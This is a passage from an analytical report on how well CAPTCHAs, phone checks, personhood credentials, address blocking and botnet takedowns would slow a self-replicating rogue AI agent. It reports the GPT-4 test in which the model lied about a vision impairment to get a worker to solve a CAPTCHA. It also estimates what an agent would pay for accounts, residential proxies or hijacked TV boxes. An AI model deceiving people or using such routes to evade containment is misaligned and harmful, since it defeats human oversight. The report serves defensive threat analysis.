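Any check that delays agents also delays the people who have to complete it. People take about seven seconds to solve a puzzle in *VIPER Strike*. In the earlier example of a site with 100,000 false alarms a day, giving each wrongly flagged visitor a puzzle would take about 194 hours of human time daily, or roughly two hours for each of the 99 rogue sessions caught. Between 5,000 and 12,000 of those visitors would fail their first attempt. Showing the puzzle in all 100 million sessions would take about a thousand times as much human time.

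Some people leave instead of trying again. The United Nations University cites a case in which the share of visitors who completed a sign-up form rose from 48% to 64% after the site replaced its CAPTCHA with invisible spam detection. If nothing else changed, the CAPTCHA had been driving away a quarter of the people who would otherwise have signed up. That is probably an overestimate, since some of the extra sign-ups may have been bots the CAPTCHA had blocked. The figure also comes from a single site, and a long or badly designed puzzle would drive away more visitors than a short one.

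The university concludes that CAPTCHAs increasingly fail to stop bots but reliably stop customers. The claim about bots is slightly overstated, because models performed poorly when Song and colleagues checked the models' actions. But those stricter checks depend on watching how a visitor behaves. According to the university, reCAPTCHA collects information including browsing history and previously visited websites. Invisible scoring saves people time but reduces their privacy, and someone who blocks tracking may get more puzzles.

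The average times also don't show which people CAPTCHAs burden most. The ten people in *VIPER Strike* were students and university staff aged 20 to 35, who are likely to be faster than the general population. An older person may take much longer, and someone with a tremor may be unable to drag a puzzle piece precisely. Checks on pointer movement could also misclassify someone who uses only a keyboard as a program. Blind people cannot solve picture puzzles, so many sites offer an audio version, which people who are also deaf cannot use. Sites cannot make such alternatives much easier than the original puzzle, because they have no way to limit access to the people who need them.

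## How much do markets in human help weaken these checks?

Buying a way past the usual sign-up checks costs very little. In 2010, people solved CAPTCHAs for about a tenth of a cent each, and in 2025 getting past the phone check on a new British or American account cost 10 to 26 cents on average. These prices would barely matter to an agent that needs one account and can pay for it. They matter more to an agent that needs many accounts or has no money.

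### How a test becomes a price

A program can pay a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Making the puzzle harder doesn't help much, because a paid worker can solve almost anything ordinary visitors can. Phone checks have a similar weakness. The site texts a code to a phone number on the assumption that each number belongs to a separate customer, but a business with thousands of SIM cards (the chips that give phones their numbers) can receive codes for anyone who pays.

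Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, therefore treated the CAPTCHA as a cost of doing business. If an attempt costs p and succeeds with probability q, each success costs p/q on average. Abuse pays only if an account is worth more than that. They estimated that a spammer advertising medicines earned about $0.00001 per message. At $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, a new email account had to send about 100 messages before it made a profit. If the email company had closed the account sooner, the spammer would have lost money, even though the CAPTCHA had failed to stop the sign-up.

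This reasoning applies only partly to a rogue agent, which might pay whatever it could afford for an account that gave it access to computers or a hosted model.

### The 2010 market in CAPTCHA solving

Motoyama and colleagues studied the market as both customers and workers. Over about five months, they paid eight services to solve puzzles from some 25 popular websites and a large CAPTCHA provider. To avoid helping anyone abuse a website, they never used the solutions they bought, and they sent each puzzle they received as workers back to the same service for someone else to solve.

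Prices ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand puzzles. Half the answers arrived within 14 seconds and three-quarters within 20, fast enough for most websites. At all but one service, 86% to 89% of the answers were correct. The largest service solved between 27 and 41 puzzles a second without reaching its limit, which implied that at least 400 to 500 people were working. At that speed, a million puzzles would take seven to ten hours.

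Wages for solving CAPTCHAs fell from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to between 50 and 75 cents in 2010, as the work moved from Eastern Europe to China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam. One service published the earnings of its 100 best-paid workers, who averaged $106 a month until a bonus cut reduced the average to $47.

Workers also adapted to new puzzles. When the team submitted unfamiliar puzzles that involved picking out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs, workers at the most expensive service solved 40% of them over 12 days and improved steadily. Another service began selling solutions to the real version about five weeks after Microsoft put it on one of its sites. The service charged double its normal price and got 46.5% right.

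Software was a poor alternative to hired workers at the time. Motoyama and colleagues supposed that a program with 30% accuracy cost $10,000 to write. It would need to give 20 million correct answers before it became cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand, and websites usually changed their puzzles long before that. General-purpose AI models have since weakened this argument, but where they still fail, an agent can hire a person, which limits how much money and time a CAPTCHA can take. Claude Mythos 5 spent hours on puzzles that a hired worker could probably have solved in seconds.

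### What a phone check costs

By 2010, Google was asking some new users for a phone number, typically after several sign-ups from one address. Motoyama and colleagues heard that bulk Gmail accounts, once about $8 per thousand, had become hard to buy at any price. They expected criminals to respond by making money from hijacked smartphones, but the market that developed relies largely on banks of SIM cards.

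*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced COTSI, an index that tracks the daily price of phone verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and chose four or five of the larger ones that published their prices and stock. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, each average is weighted by the number of verifications on offer, so a vendor with a large stock counts for more, whether or not anybody buys from it. These are also asking prices, and a cheap verification may not work.

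The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025) reports that attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with phone numbers from one big provider and over 90% with numbers from another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Many platforms reject cheap virtual numbers, which often carry a label identifying the business service that issued them, but a number on an ordinary SIM card looks like any other customer's. If buyers pay for failed attempts, a 21% success rate makes each working account cost nearly five times the listed price.

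| Average price of one verification, year to July 2025 | |
|---|---|
| *By country* | |
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |
| *By platform, worldwide* | |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Shopify, Grindr | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. A website benefits from these high prices only if it requires a local number. On most platforms, someone can register an account in one country and use it in another, so the price of an account depends largely on the cheapest country the platform accepts. WhatsApp and Telegram are partial exceptions because other users can see an account's number and therefore its country. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification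 prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but the researchers found no such link on platforms like Facebook and Instagram. If extra demand caused the increases, as the researchers believe, a replicator that suddenly bought large numbers of accounts would also push up the price it paid.

COTSI also lists verifications for cloud companies, OpenAI, online banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. The market therefore covers some of the firms that could otherwise act as chokepoints for an agent. A phone number alone is unlikely to be enough to rent a powerful machine or open a bank account, since these firms generally also ask for a means of payment or proof of identity.

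### What police have seized

On 10 October 2025, police raided a business in Latvia that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. The Latvian State Police, in *International operation "SIMcartel"* (2025), reported seizing five servers, 40,000 SIM cards and 1,200 SIM boxes, which each hold many cards. They estimate that customers used its numbers to create about 50 million accounts on more than 160 online services. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests across the wider operation.

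The number of accounts is much too large for the cards police found. If each card had opened one account on each of 160 services, the total would have been 6.4 million. The business must have used many more cards over the years, reused its numbers, or both. Seizing cards removes only the current stock, so taking the servers and websites and arresting the suspected organiser probably did more damage. Victims' known losses came to nearly €5 million, or about ten euro cents per account. Police have presumably not found every victim, but most accounts must have earned criminals very little from fraud, which would explain why buyers need them to be cheap.

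American investigators have seized far more equipment. HSToday's *ICE HSI Dismantles 'SIM Farms' in Nationwide Cyber Fraud Crackdown* reports more than 500,000 SIM cards, over 1,900 SIM boxes and 68 disrupted farms since 2024. ExecutiveGov points out that these are running totals, not the results of the June and July 2026 operation that prompted the announcement. About 300,000 of the cards probably came from a single investigation around New York, described in HSToday's *Homeland Security Uncovers Massive Expansion of Telecom Plot*. These investigations had led to one criminal arrest and 11 administrative ones, so most of the operators may be free to start again. The authorities describe the farms as mainly used to send fraudulent texts and calls, so closing them may have had little effect on the supply of fake accounts.

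None of these announcements includes prices from both before and after the raids. The best evidence that enforcement can reduce supply comes from a Russian law against registering accounts for other people. The University of Cambridge reports that vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers by September 2025. Vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries, so buyers could switch to those.

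Britain's ban on SIM farms offers a second test. The Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) gives guidance on the new offences under the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The ban was taking effect in early November, according to the press release *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026), which also announced eight arrests after the mobile company shared its intelligence with police. The index should show whether British verifications still cost around ten cents. Even if they become as expensive as Australian ones, an agent could use a number from another country on any site that accepts foreign numbers.

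### Can an agent do the hiring?

The customers in these markets have usually been people using programs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes the first case of an AI model hiring a worker to draw wide attention. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, was testing whether an early version of GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself. In one exercise, the model messaged a worker on an odd-job website for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. The model, which had been told to reason aloud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

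The researchers chose the task, pointed the model toward hiring someone and carried out its actions in the browser. The episode showed that the model could produce a plausible lie when the task called for one, but not that it could find a worker, open an account and pay by itself. The Alignment Research Center concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating autonomously. Current agents can operate a browser without such help, so the practical steps of hiring someone are a much smaller obstacle than in 2023.

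Since early 2026, some websites have offered people for hire specifically to AI agents. One advertised tens of thousands of registered workers within days of opening in February. That number is a poor measure of demand, because registering is free and many people probably signed up out of curiosity. Reece Rogers, who looked for work on one of these sites for a *WIRED* article, earned nothing in two days and found that much of the work on offer was publicity for AI start-ups. A better measure would be the number of tasks that agents paid for and people finished, excluding those where a person told the agent what to post, but there seem to be no independent figures for this.

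Websites where AI agents can hire people probably add little to what a rogue agent could already do, since a worker on an ordinary job site often can't tell who is writing the messages. They might even be easier to police, because the company running the site can keep the task descriptions and payment records and refuse a customer.

An agent still needs money to hire anyone. For one like Mythos 5, which could not raise the money for a phone number, a price of ten cents is as much of a barrier as ten dollars.

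### One account and a million

The table below shows these prices multiplied by the number of accounts, assuming that every purchase works and that buying in bulk does not change the price.

| Check | One account | A million accounts |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA, at the lowest 2010 price | $0.001 | $1,000 |
| Phone check, UK average | $0.10 | $100,000 |
| Phone check, US average | $0.26 | $260,000 |
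| Phone check, Japanese average | $4.93 | $4.93 million |

At the American price, passing one phone check costs about as much as renting a single-processor machine for 8 to 16 minutes, using the kind of machine that could run Palisade's smaller models. An agent that can afford to rent such a machine can easily afford one account, but a million accounts would be a serious expense for anyone except a large criminal group or a government.

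How much this slows a replicator depends on where its money comes from. A replicator with a fixed sum M can open at most M/c accounts at a price of c each. If it starts with $1,000, earns nothing and needs a new account for every copy, it could reach about 3,800 copies at the American price, after nearly 12 doublings, but only about 200 at the Japanese price.

If each copy earns money, the price of a verification delays new copies instead of capping their number. A copy that made a profit of a dollar a day would need about six hours to save for an American verification and almost five days for a Japanese one. In the earlier illustration with household devices, each copy makes another every 4.3 days on average. Saving up first would lengthen this to about 4.6 days at the American price, which would hardly affect the outbreak. At the Japanese price, the average would be about 9.3 days, giving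 defenders about twice as long to remove each copy.

Many replicators would avoid most of this cost by breaking into computers or sharing one account. A model's host can make sharing harder by limiting each account's usage and quickly closing suspicious accounts. If 10,000 copies each need an account, replacing all the accounts at the American price costs $2,600. Doing so once a month is a minor expense, but if the host closes the accounts every day, replacing them costs nearly $950,000 a year. Fast detection can therefore make a cheap check expensive to pass, as it does for spammers when their email accounts are closed before the hundredth message.

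Websites can also apply stricter checks to anyone who opens many accounts. Motoyama and colleagues recommend using CAPTCHAs for the first few sign-ups and adding costlier checks at about the point where an abuser would start to profit. This spares most honest customers the costlier checks. It works only if the site can tell that many sign-ups have the same source, which is harder when each comes through a different household's internet connection.

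### Credentials that each person can get only once

A worker who spends 14 seconds on each CAPTCHA can solve about 2,000 in an eight-hour day, and one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a check that people could not sell repeatedly. A trusted issuer, such as a government, would confirm that someone is a real person who has not already received a credential from that issuer. The person could then use cryptography to prove to a website that they hold a valid credential, without revealing their name or which credential it is. Each site would see a different pseudonym for the same person, so it could allow one account per person but could not match its pseudonyms with those on other sites.

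People can weaken these checks by selling or lending their credentials. CoinDesk reported in 2023 that a black market had appeared in China for credentials from a project that scans people's irises. Adler and colleagues discuss making credentials expire or asking holders to prove again that they are present, but a willing seller could also cooperate with a repeat check for a further fee.

Even so, with a limit of one credential per person, a buyer who wanted a million accounts on one site would need credentials from a million people, instead of a few hundred workers or a room full of SIM cards. Finding and paying that many sellers would be slow, and some might reveal the scheme. Sellers who wanted to use the site themselves would charge more, since they would be giving up their own account. But those with no interest in the site might sell very cheaply, and because of the privacy protections,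 a ban on one site would not carry over to others.

The limit would help much less against a single agent, which needs only one willing lender. Some owners will also let their own AI assistants use their credentials for ordinary errands. If such an assistant later escaped its owner's control, it might still be able to prove that a real person had once obtained the credential. Websites would need to give owners a quick way to cancel a lent credential, and owners would have to notice that something was wrong before they could cancel it.

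The case for credentials is therefore strongest where the concern is volume, such as thousands of free trials of a hosted model. A site that required credentials would also shut out people who could not get one or did not trust the issuer. A few careless or corrupt issuers would be enough to defeat the limit, because each could create credentials for people who do not exist.

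## How much do residential proxies weaken blocking by address?

Residential proxies make it almost useless to block a single address, because the proxy customer can switch to another household's address. They do much less to hide a visitor's browser, behaviour or account. Police and technology companies acted against several of the largest proxy networks between 2024 and 2026. Less than six months after the action against IPIDEA, the network with the best published measurements, it was bigger than before.

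### Why home addresses are hard to block

A website loses few customers by blocking a data centre, since hardly anyone browses from one. Data-centre addresses also come in large blocks, each with a single owner who usually has an abuse desk. CrowdSec's *Inside a Residential Proxy Botnet* (2026), a post by a firm that sells bot detection, compares two scraping networks. One used 80,000 addresses in ranges that belonged to a few organisations, and every address in a range took part, so the ranges were easy to spot. The other was a single bot whose requests came from 51,000 home addresses, which were scattered among ordinary broadband providers and also used by real people.

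Spreading requests this widely defeats a rate limit on each address. If a site allowed each address 100 page views an hour, a bot with 51,000 addresses could make 5.1 million views an hour. To hold the bot to 100 an hour, the site would have to limit each household to one page view about every three weeks.

Blocking the addresses outright would harm bystanders. Internet providers often put many customers behind one address, particularly on mobile networks, because IPv4 addresses are scarce. A site that blocks one address may shut out hundreds of people to stop one bot, and it usually can't tell beforehand how many people share it. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) proposes finding shared addresses from traffic volume alone, because many users produce a smooth daily rise and fall in requests. A site could use this to avoid the most harmful blocks, though it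 would also spare bots behind shared addresses.

Proxy traffic also moves between home addresses too quickly for reputation lists to keep up. It reaches the internet through a household device called a proxy exit. Santos's 2026 study for the security firm Bitsight, *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems*, found that an exit often serves for only one or two sessions before another replaces it. By the time a list includes the exit's address, the customer is using a different one and the block affects the household.

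A new address does not change the visitor's browser, however, and Fayolle and colleagues found that browser fingerprints were a much better clue than addresses. CrowdSec also recommends fingerprinting, although it has a commercial interest in that advice. Fingerprinting would work less well against an agent that uses an ordinary browser.

### How households end up in proxy networks

Some people knowingly join proxy networks, selling their unused internet capacity for small payments. The network operator Lumen, which tracks botnets across its own cables, points out that this often breaks the household's contract with its internet provider. If the device is a phone, the Wi-Fi of any café where it connects also becomes part of the proxy network.

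Others join without noticing, because an app they installed contains a proxy company's code. CrowdSec describes apps that let users choose between watching adverts, paying, and sharing idle capacity. The proxy-tracking firm Spur found proxy code in 42% of the apps available for LG's smart TVs and in more than a quarter of those for Samsung's, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). The share of televisions with proxy code may be different, because an owner may install only a few popular apps.

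Some devices are infected before anyone buys them, so people can end up with one without being careless. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports Google's finding that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, shipped Android TV boxes with malicious software and sold criminal groups access to them. The same software was also in karaoke machines, digital signs and remote healthcare devices.

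Proxy companies can also rent blocks of residential IP addresses from internet providers, without involving any household. Santos considers this one of the more legitimate sources.

### How many addresses are for sale?

*Resident Evil* (Mi, Feng and colleagues, 2019) was the first large study of residential proxies. In 2017, Mi and colleagues paid $2,800 for five proxy services and sent 62 million labelled requests through them to their own web servers. The servers recorded 6.18 million different addresses, about one for every ten requests. Mi and colleagues judged 95% of these to be residential, and public blocklists contained only 2.2% of them. They also found that 237,029 of the devices relaying requests were internet-connected devices such as cameras. None of the five companies relied entirely on people who had consented, though all claimed to use volunteers.

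Santos repeated the exercise on a larger scale between January and March 2026, choosing 30 services known for weak checks on their customers. Over 55 days, these services supplied 53.3 million different addresses, and as many as 8.4 million in a single day. In July 2026, Lumen counted nearly 20 million addresses a day across more than 30 networks that it considered malicious. The two daily counts can't be used to measure growth in the market, because Lumen can observe traffic between infected devices and their controllers, whereas Santos could count only the exits that the services assigned to a paying customer.

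The number of addresses can differ greatly from the number of devices, as it did with Code Red, because one device may use several addresses in a month and several infected devices may share one address. Sellers also exaggerate. Santos found that services often advertise more than 50 million addresses but have between 10,000 and 2.5 million available at once. Official figures can be just as misleading. Dutch police said one service they disrupted had 17 million addresses, but Lumen had been counting 100,000 to 200,000 victims.

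About 15% of the addresses in Santos's study also contacted servers that Bitsight runs to catch malware, on the same day that they served as exits. Santos treats this as a strict minimum for the share of infected exits, because much malware never contacts those servers, and estimates that the true rate for IPIDEA was close to 50%. But shared addresses can inflate the 15% figure. If 200 customers use one address, the infected device and the proxy exit may belong to different people. The figure is good evidence that infection is common in this market, but it is not a firm lower limit.

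### Can defenders detect proxy traffic?

Public lists of bad addresses miss nearly all proxy exits, so researchers have looked for traces of the relay instead. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) reviews this work, including a method that uses network measurements to identify scrapers behind home addresses. One trace is a noticeable difference in response time between the household's device, which may be close to the website, and the customer's computer, which may be on another continent. A slow home network or an ordinary privacy service could produce a similar difference.

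An internet provider is in a better position because it carries both the traffic between the household's device and the proxy company and the traffic to the website. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) trained classifiers to recognise both kinds and reports that they detect them early in a connection and with high precision, so most of the traffic they flag is proxy traffic. They could still miss much of it, and their precision falls when proxy traffic is rare, as it does with rogue sessions. For example, if 2% of a site's visits came through proxies, and a detector caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about a third of the flagged visits would come from ordinary households.

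Internet providers do not yet seem to be using this advantage fully. *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) describes American providers as alarmed by a threat they know exists but can't see well. Lumen urges them to check how many of their customers' devices communicate with known proxy controllers. These controllers are mostly servers with fixed addresses, so blocking them by address still works reasonably well, even though blocking by address fails for websites that receive the proxy traffic.

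### What happened after each disruption

| Network | Reported size | Main action | Measured loss | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 911 S5 | 19 million addresses in total | Infrastructure dismantled and alleged administrator arrested, May 2024 | Unknown | No known return |
| BADBOX 2.0 | Over 10 million devices | Control traffic cut, then a lawsuit, 2025 | 500,000 devices cut off by March | Growing again within months |
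| IPIDEA | About 8.5 million addresses a day | Websites and control domains taken down, January 2026 | About 40% at first, 25% for months | Bigger than before by July 2026 |
| Aisuru and Kimwolf | 1 million to 4 million devices | Domains and servers seized, March 2026 | Unknown | Kimwolf reported active months later |

911 S5 sold access to millions of home computers running Windows. The U.S. Justice Department linked it to more than 19 million addresses, including 613,841 in the United States. According to Cybersecurity News' *911 S5 Botnet with 19 Million IP Addresses Dismantled & Admin Arrested*, the service ran from 2014 until it shut down in July 2022, and later came back. The 2024 operation that dismantled it also led to the arrest of its alleged creator and operator, which probably made another revival harder. Santos puts its revenue at about $99 million, so others had a strong incentive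 to serve its customers.

BADBOX 2.0 consisted of cheap Android devices without Google's security certification, many of them infected before sale. Its operators changed their targets and tactics after a disruption in 2023, according to Claremont Graduate University (2025). Red Hot Cyber reports that defenders had cut 500,000 devices off from their controllers by March 2025, but that the FBI then saw the botnet growing as people bought more infected products. Google put it at over 10 million devices when it sued the operators that July, but measuring the March action against that figure would be misleading because security firms estimated about one million devices in March. The tenfold difference probably reflects how much of the botnet each group could see more than sudden growth.

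The proxy network IPIDEA advertised 6.1 million addresses, updated daily, according to The Hacker News (2026). In late January 2026, Google and its partners took down the domains behind IPIDEA's websites and control servers, and Google set Android's built-in protection to remove apps that contained IPIDEA's code. Lumen first measured a drop from about 8.5 million proxies a day to 5 million, according to Particle.news' *Google-Led Operation Cuts IPIDEA Proxy Network by About 40%*. Lumen later reported that traffic had dropped by about a third and that the number of victims stayed a quarter lower for months. By early July, IPIDEA had close to ten million addresses a day, more than before the disruption.

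Santos's records help to explain the recovery. Google's action had interrupted IPIDEA's sales but left most of the infected devices running. Santos recorded no IPIDEA exits for 24 days, mainly because the websites were down and the researchers could not buy more credit. On 15 February, it found nearly 430,000 exits on rival services that were infected with Vo1d, malware that had supplied IPIDEA. IPIDEA's services became visible again around 25 February, with 2.24 million exits on the first day.

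Proxy companies also buy addresses from each other. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) acknowledges that companies whose own networks shrink start reselling their competitors' addresses. The post announced an action with the FBI against NetNut, a publicly traded company's network of at least two million devices. Lumen had found direct links between NetNut and IPIDEA, so the action removed one possible source of replacement addresses for IPIDEA. Shares in the company that runs NetNut fell by about 67% in a week, according to Krebs on Security. Legal action may therefore discourage listed companies and their investors even where it does not reduce the number of infected devices.

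The Videostrong action in November 2026 went further up the supply chain. Google stopped working with the manufacturer and took legal action to remove the domains and servers that controlled its boxes. Google expects this to cut proxy companies and advertising fraudsters off from at least ten million more devices. This is a participant's forecast about an operation only a month old, and IPIDEA's recovery took five months to become clear.

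### Aisuru and Kimwolf

The Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets were built mainly for denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it stops working, but they also depended on the proxy business. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Aisuru's operators changed their software to make infected devices easier to rent out as proxies. Kimwolf, which grew out of Aisuru in October 2025, spread through poorly secured proxy services to other devices in the same homes. By December, it had about 1.8 million devices, according to TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices*.

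The security firm Synthient published the weakness on 2 January 2026, and dozens of proxy companies fixed it. Krebs on Security credits this with helping to break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces that were easier for network operators to handle. The fixes reached more devices than any seizure could have, because each company's fix protected every home on its network at once. But resellers were slower to act, and other botnets copied the technique.

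SC Media's *Over 500 Aisuru, Kimwolf botnet C2 servers severed* reports that Lumen, a network operator, cut off 550 of the botnets' control servers in four months, but the botnets' operators quickly moved to new ones. On 19 March, American authorities seized domains and virtual servers belonging to Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets* puts the four botnets' combined size at more than three million devices. Akamai, a content delivery network that took part in the operation, estimated one million to four million devices for Aisuru and Kimwolf. In May, Canadian police arrested a man accused of running Kimwolf.

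CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* describes a version that was still active months later and was much harder to separate from its controllers. Unit 42, the research team that analysed this version, found it on 3 February and linked its changes to takedown efforts in December 2025. The botnet had therefore already adapted to earlier takedown efforts before the March seizures, so these changes were not a response to those seizures.

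Cloudflare (2026) counted more than 8,200 denial-of-service attacks an hour between July and September and described a shift toward shorter, more frequent ones. This would make sense if enforcement broke up the largest botnets without removing most of their devices, though attackers may have had other reasons to change.

### Do the legitimate uses justify the market?

Proxy companies say that their customers use home addresses for ordinary business, such as checking how prices or adverts appear in another country. Some do, and security researchers are customers too, but the evidence on how much of the traffic these uses account for is poor. Mi and colleagues found that security tools flagged 9.4% of the destinations as malicious, but traffic to the other destinations can also be abusive, such as when someone tries stolen passwords on a shop's login page. Google counted 316 groups of attackers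 using suspected NetNut exits in one week in June 2026, which shows that abuse was widespread but not what share of customers were abusers.

Some demand for proxies comes from AI companies, which Lumen has seen using them to collect training data in ways that avoid websites' rules. Many of these companies would presumably call this legitimate, though the websites would not. Their spending helps fund networks that a rogue agent could use.

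The stronger objection to the residential proxy market is that some of its addresses come from hijacked devices, such as TV boxes. A company that wants to check its adverts in Brazil could instead use paid volunteers or rent addresses from an internet provider. Volunteers' addresses are just as hard for websites to block as hijacked ones, but proxy companies could also verify their customers and cut off abusers. Resale weakens such checks. Mi and colleagues found a reseller that accepted Bitcoin and did no background checks, but sent traffic through the network of a larger company that did check its customers.

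### What this means for AI agents

An agent on a rented server could buy access to residential IP addresses, as scrapers do. Santos gives a typical price of $3 per gigabyte, so loading a three-megabyte web page would cost about a cent. Many services accept cryptocurrency and ask for no identification. As with phone checks, the price is a barrier only to an agent that has no money or needs enormous volume.

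Proxies would also undermine the address blocking simulated by Moore and colleagues, who assumed that the address in the logs belongs to the infected machine. If an agent works through proxies, blocking that address cuts off a bystander's device and leaves the agent running elsewhere.

Proxies help an agent much less when it accesses a hosted model, because extra addresses do not raise an account's rate limit. Sudden use of one account from many locations might even look suspicious.

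An agent that took over household devices wouldn't need to buy proxies, because each copy would already have a residential IP address. Many proxy exits are cheap Android TV boxes, and Anthropic ran a 26-billion-parameter model split across 15 boxes of this type. At 15 boxes per copy, the 1.3 million boxes in the Videostrong botnet could hold at most about 87,000 copies. The real number would be far lower, since many boxes may lack the 4 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic's had, and boxes in different homes would exchange data much more slowly than boxes in a laboratory.

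The Kimwolf botnet is a partial answer to Kurtzer's objection that Anthropic's test devices needed no password. More than a million household devices, mostly TV boxes and similar products, were open enough for Kimwolf to take over within a few months. It did not need them to run a language model, so its size doesn't show whether they are suitable for running one.

A household that unplugs an infected TV box removes both a proxy exit and a possible host for a small model, and a shop that stops selling the product protects many households. But Lumen often finds several kinds of proxy malware on the same device, so cutting off one controller can leave the box open to another intruder, whether a criminal or an AI agent.

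## What have botnet takedowns achieved?

Botnet takedowns have often cut criminals off from the machines they hijacked, but have been much less successful at cleaning those machines or stopping the operators for long. In 2014, the US government and its partners freed nearly every active computer in the GameOver Zeus botnet from its operators' control, but more than two-thirds of the infections remained about six weeks later. The operators of the Conficker worm lost control of most of their machines in 2009, yet nearly a million computers still carried the worm six years later.

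Cutting off control of an ordinary botnet achieves a lot, because most hijacked machines do little harm without orders. Conficker kept spreading even without them, so cleaning the machines mattered much more.

### From mapping the network to making arrests

Investigators start by working out how infected machines find their controllers. They run the malware on isolated computers, watch what it contacts and analyze its code. For Conficker, they reconstructed the formula the worm used to generate new domain names every day. Police may also buy a criminal service to prove that it does what its sellers advertise.

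This stage can take years. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that collects data on infected machines, worked for 18 months on the takedown of Avalanche, a platform for distributing malware. German police investigated Emotet, a botnet that installed other criminals' malware, for about two and a half years before the takeover in January 2021.

Next, police or companies get court orders to redirect the botnet's domains and to seize or disconnect its servers. They need help from local authorities to reach servers abroad, and in Europe the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust coordinate the police and prosecutors. Everyone tries to act at the same time, because operators who keep a single working channel to the infected machines can use it to connect them to new servers.

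Once defenders control the domains, they can redirect infected machines to a sinkhole. Shadowserver sends network operators free nightly reports of the infected addresses on their networks, so they can warn their customers. Seized servers often hold stolen passwords, which the authorities can pass to services where people check whether they are victims.

If infected machines accept updates from whoever runs the control servers, police who have taken over those servers can send an update that uninstalls the malware. This is quick and does not depend on owners reading a warning. But police are then running software on private computers without asking the owners, so they need legal authority and a thoroughly tested program.

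Arrests may come at any stage or never, because botnet operators often live in countries that will not extradite them. US prosecutors published charges against a GameOver Zeus administrator when they announced the botnet's takedown, but charges alone do not put someone abroad in custody.

### How the cases compare

Agencies rarely publish how long they prepared, so the table gives the age of the malware when the main action began. That age is an upper limit on the preparation time.

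| Case | Age at the time | Size before | Immediate effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | 2 months | Millions of computers, still growing | Operators lost most of their control | Over 6 million infected in 2010, nearly 1 million about five years later |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | 2 years 8 months | 500,000 to 1 million computers | Nearly all active machines cut off | Infections down 31% after about six weeks |
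| TrickBot, 2020 | 4 years | Over 1 million computers since 2016 | 94% of known servers disabled | Active again within weeks |
| Emotet, 2021 | Nearly 7 years | 1.6 million computers over about nine months | Servers taken over, malware later removed remotely | Rebuilt after ten months |
| Qakbot, 2023 | About 15 years | 700,000 computers | Machines cut off and malware removed remotely | New infection attempts within four months |
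| StealC, June 2026 | 3 years 5 months | 140,000 computers in two weeks, counted together with Amadey | Servers and domains seized | 102 more servers seized in November |

The botnet sizes are not comparable, because some figures are for machines infected at one time and others are for all machines infected over months or years. The time to recovery is also vague, since a botnet that has sent its first new email campaign may not have returned to full size.

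TrickBot, Emotet and Qakbot belonged to a market in which one group breaks into computers and others pay for access, for example to install ransomware. StealC, which steals passwords, and Amadey, which installs other malware, serve the same market. The operators of all five therefore had paying customers waiting for them to return. Conficker's operators made money too, but they lost access to most of the computers they had infected before using them much.

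### Cutting off control

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes how infected machines tried to contact 250 new domain names every day. Defenders had to block all 250, because the operators could send new instructions by registering any one of them.

In late January 2009, Microsoft, ICANN, domain registries, antivirus companies and academics formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the names in advance. They mostly succeeded, but small errors on two occasions in March let the operators update some of the machines. The new version generated 50,000 names a day under about a hundred domain endings, and its copies could pass updates directly to each other. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) is ICANN's account of nearly a year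 of this work.

The operators used the machines they could still reach to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100 a copy, and nearly a million people bought it. Domain blocking kept most of the botnet out of the operators' control for years, and they eventually abandoned it. The blocking worked only because registries around the world kept cooperating.

Cutting Conficker off from its controllers did not stop the worm from spreading, because each copy already had all the instructions it needed to infect other machines. In the typical country, infections peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the Conficker Working Group began its work. Asghari and colleagues think they peaked then because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines.

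GameOver Zeus, which stole banking logins, had no central server to seize. Its operators had rebuilt an older program in September 2011 so that infected computers passed orders and stolen data among themselves. As a backup, according to the Shadowserver Foundation, a computer that lost contact with the others would try 1,000 generated domain names a week under six top-level domains. Defenders had to disrupt both methods together, and on 30 May 2014 they began redirecting infected computers to a substitute server that a US court had authorised.

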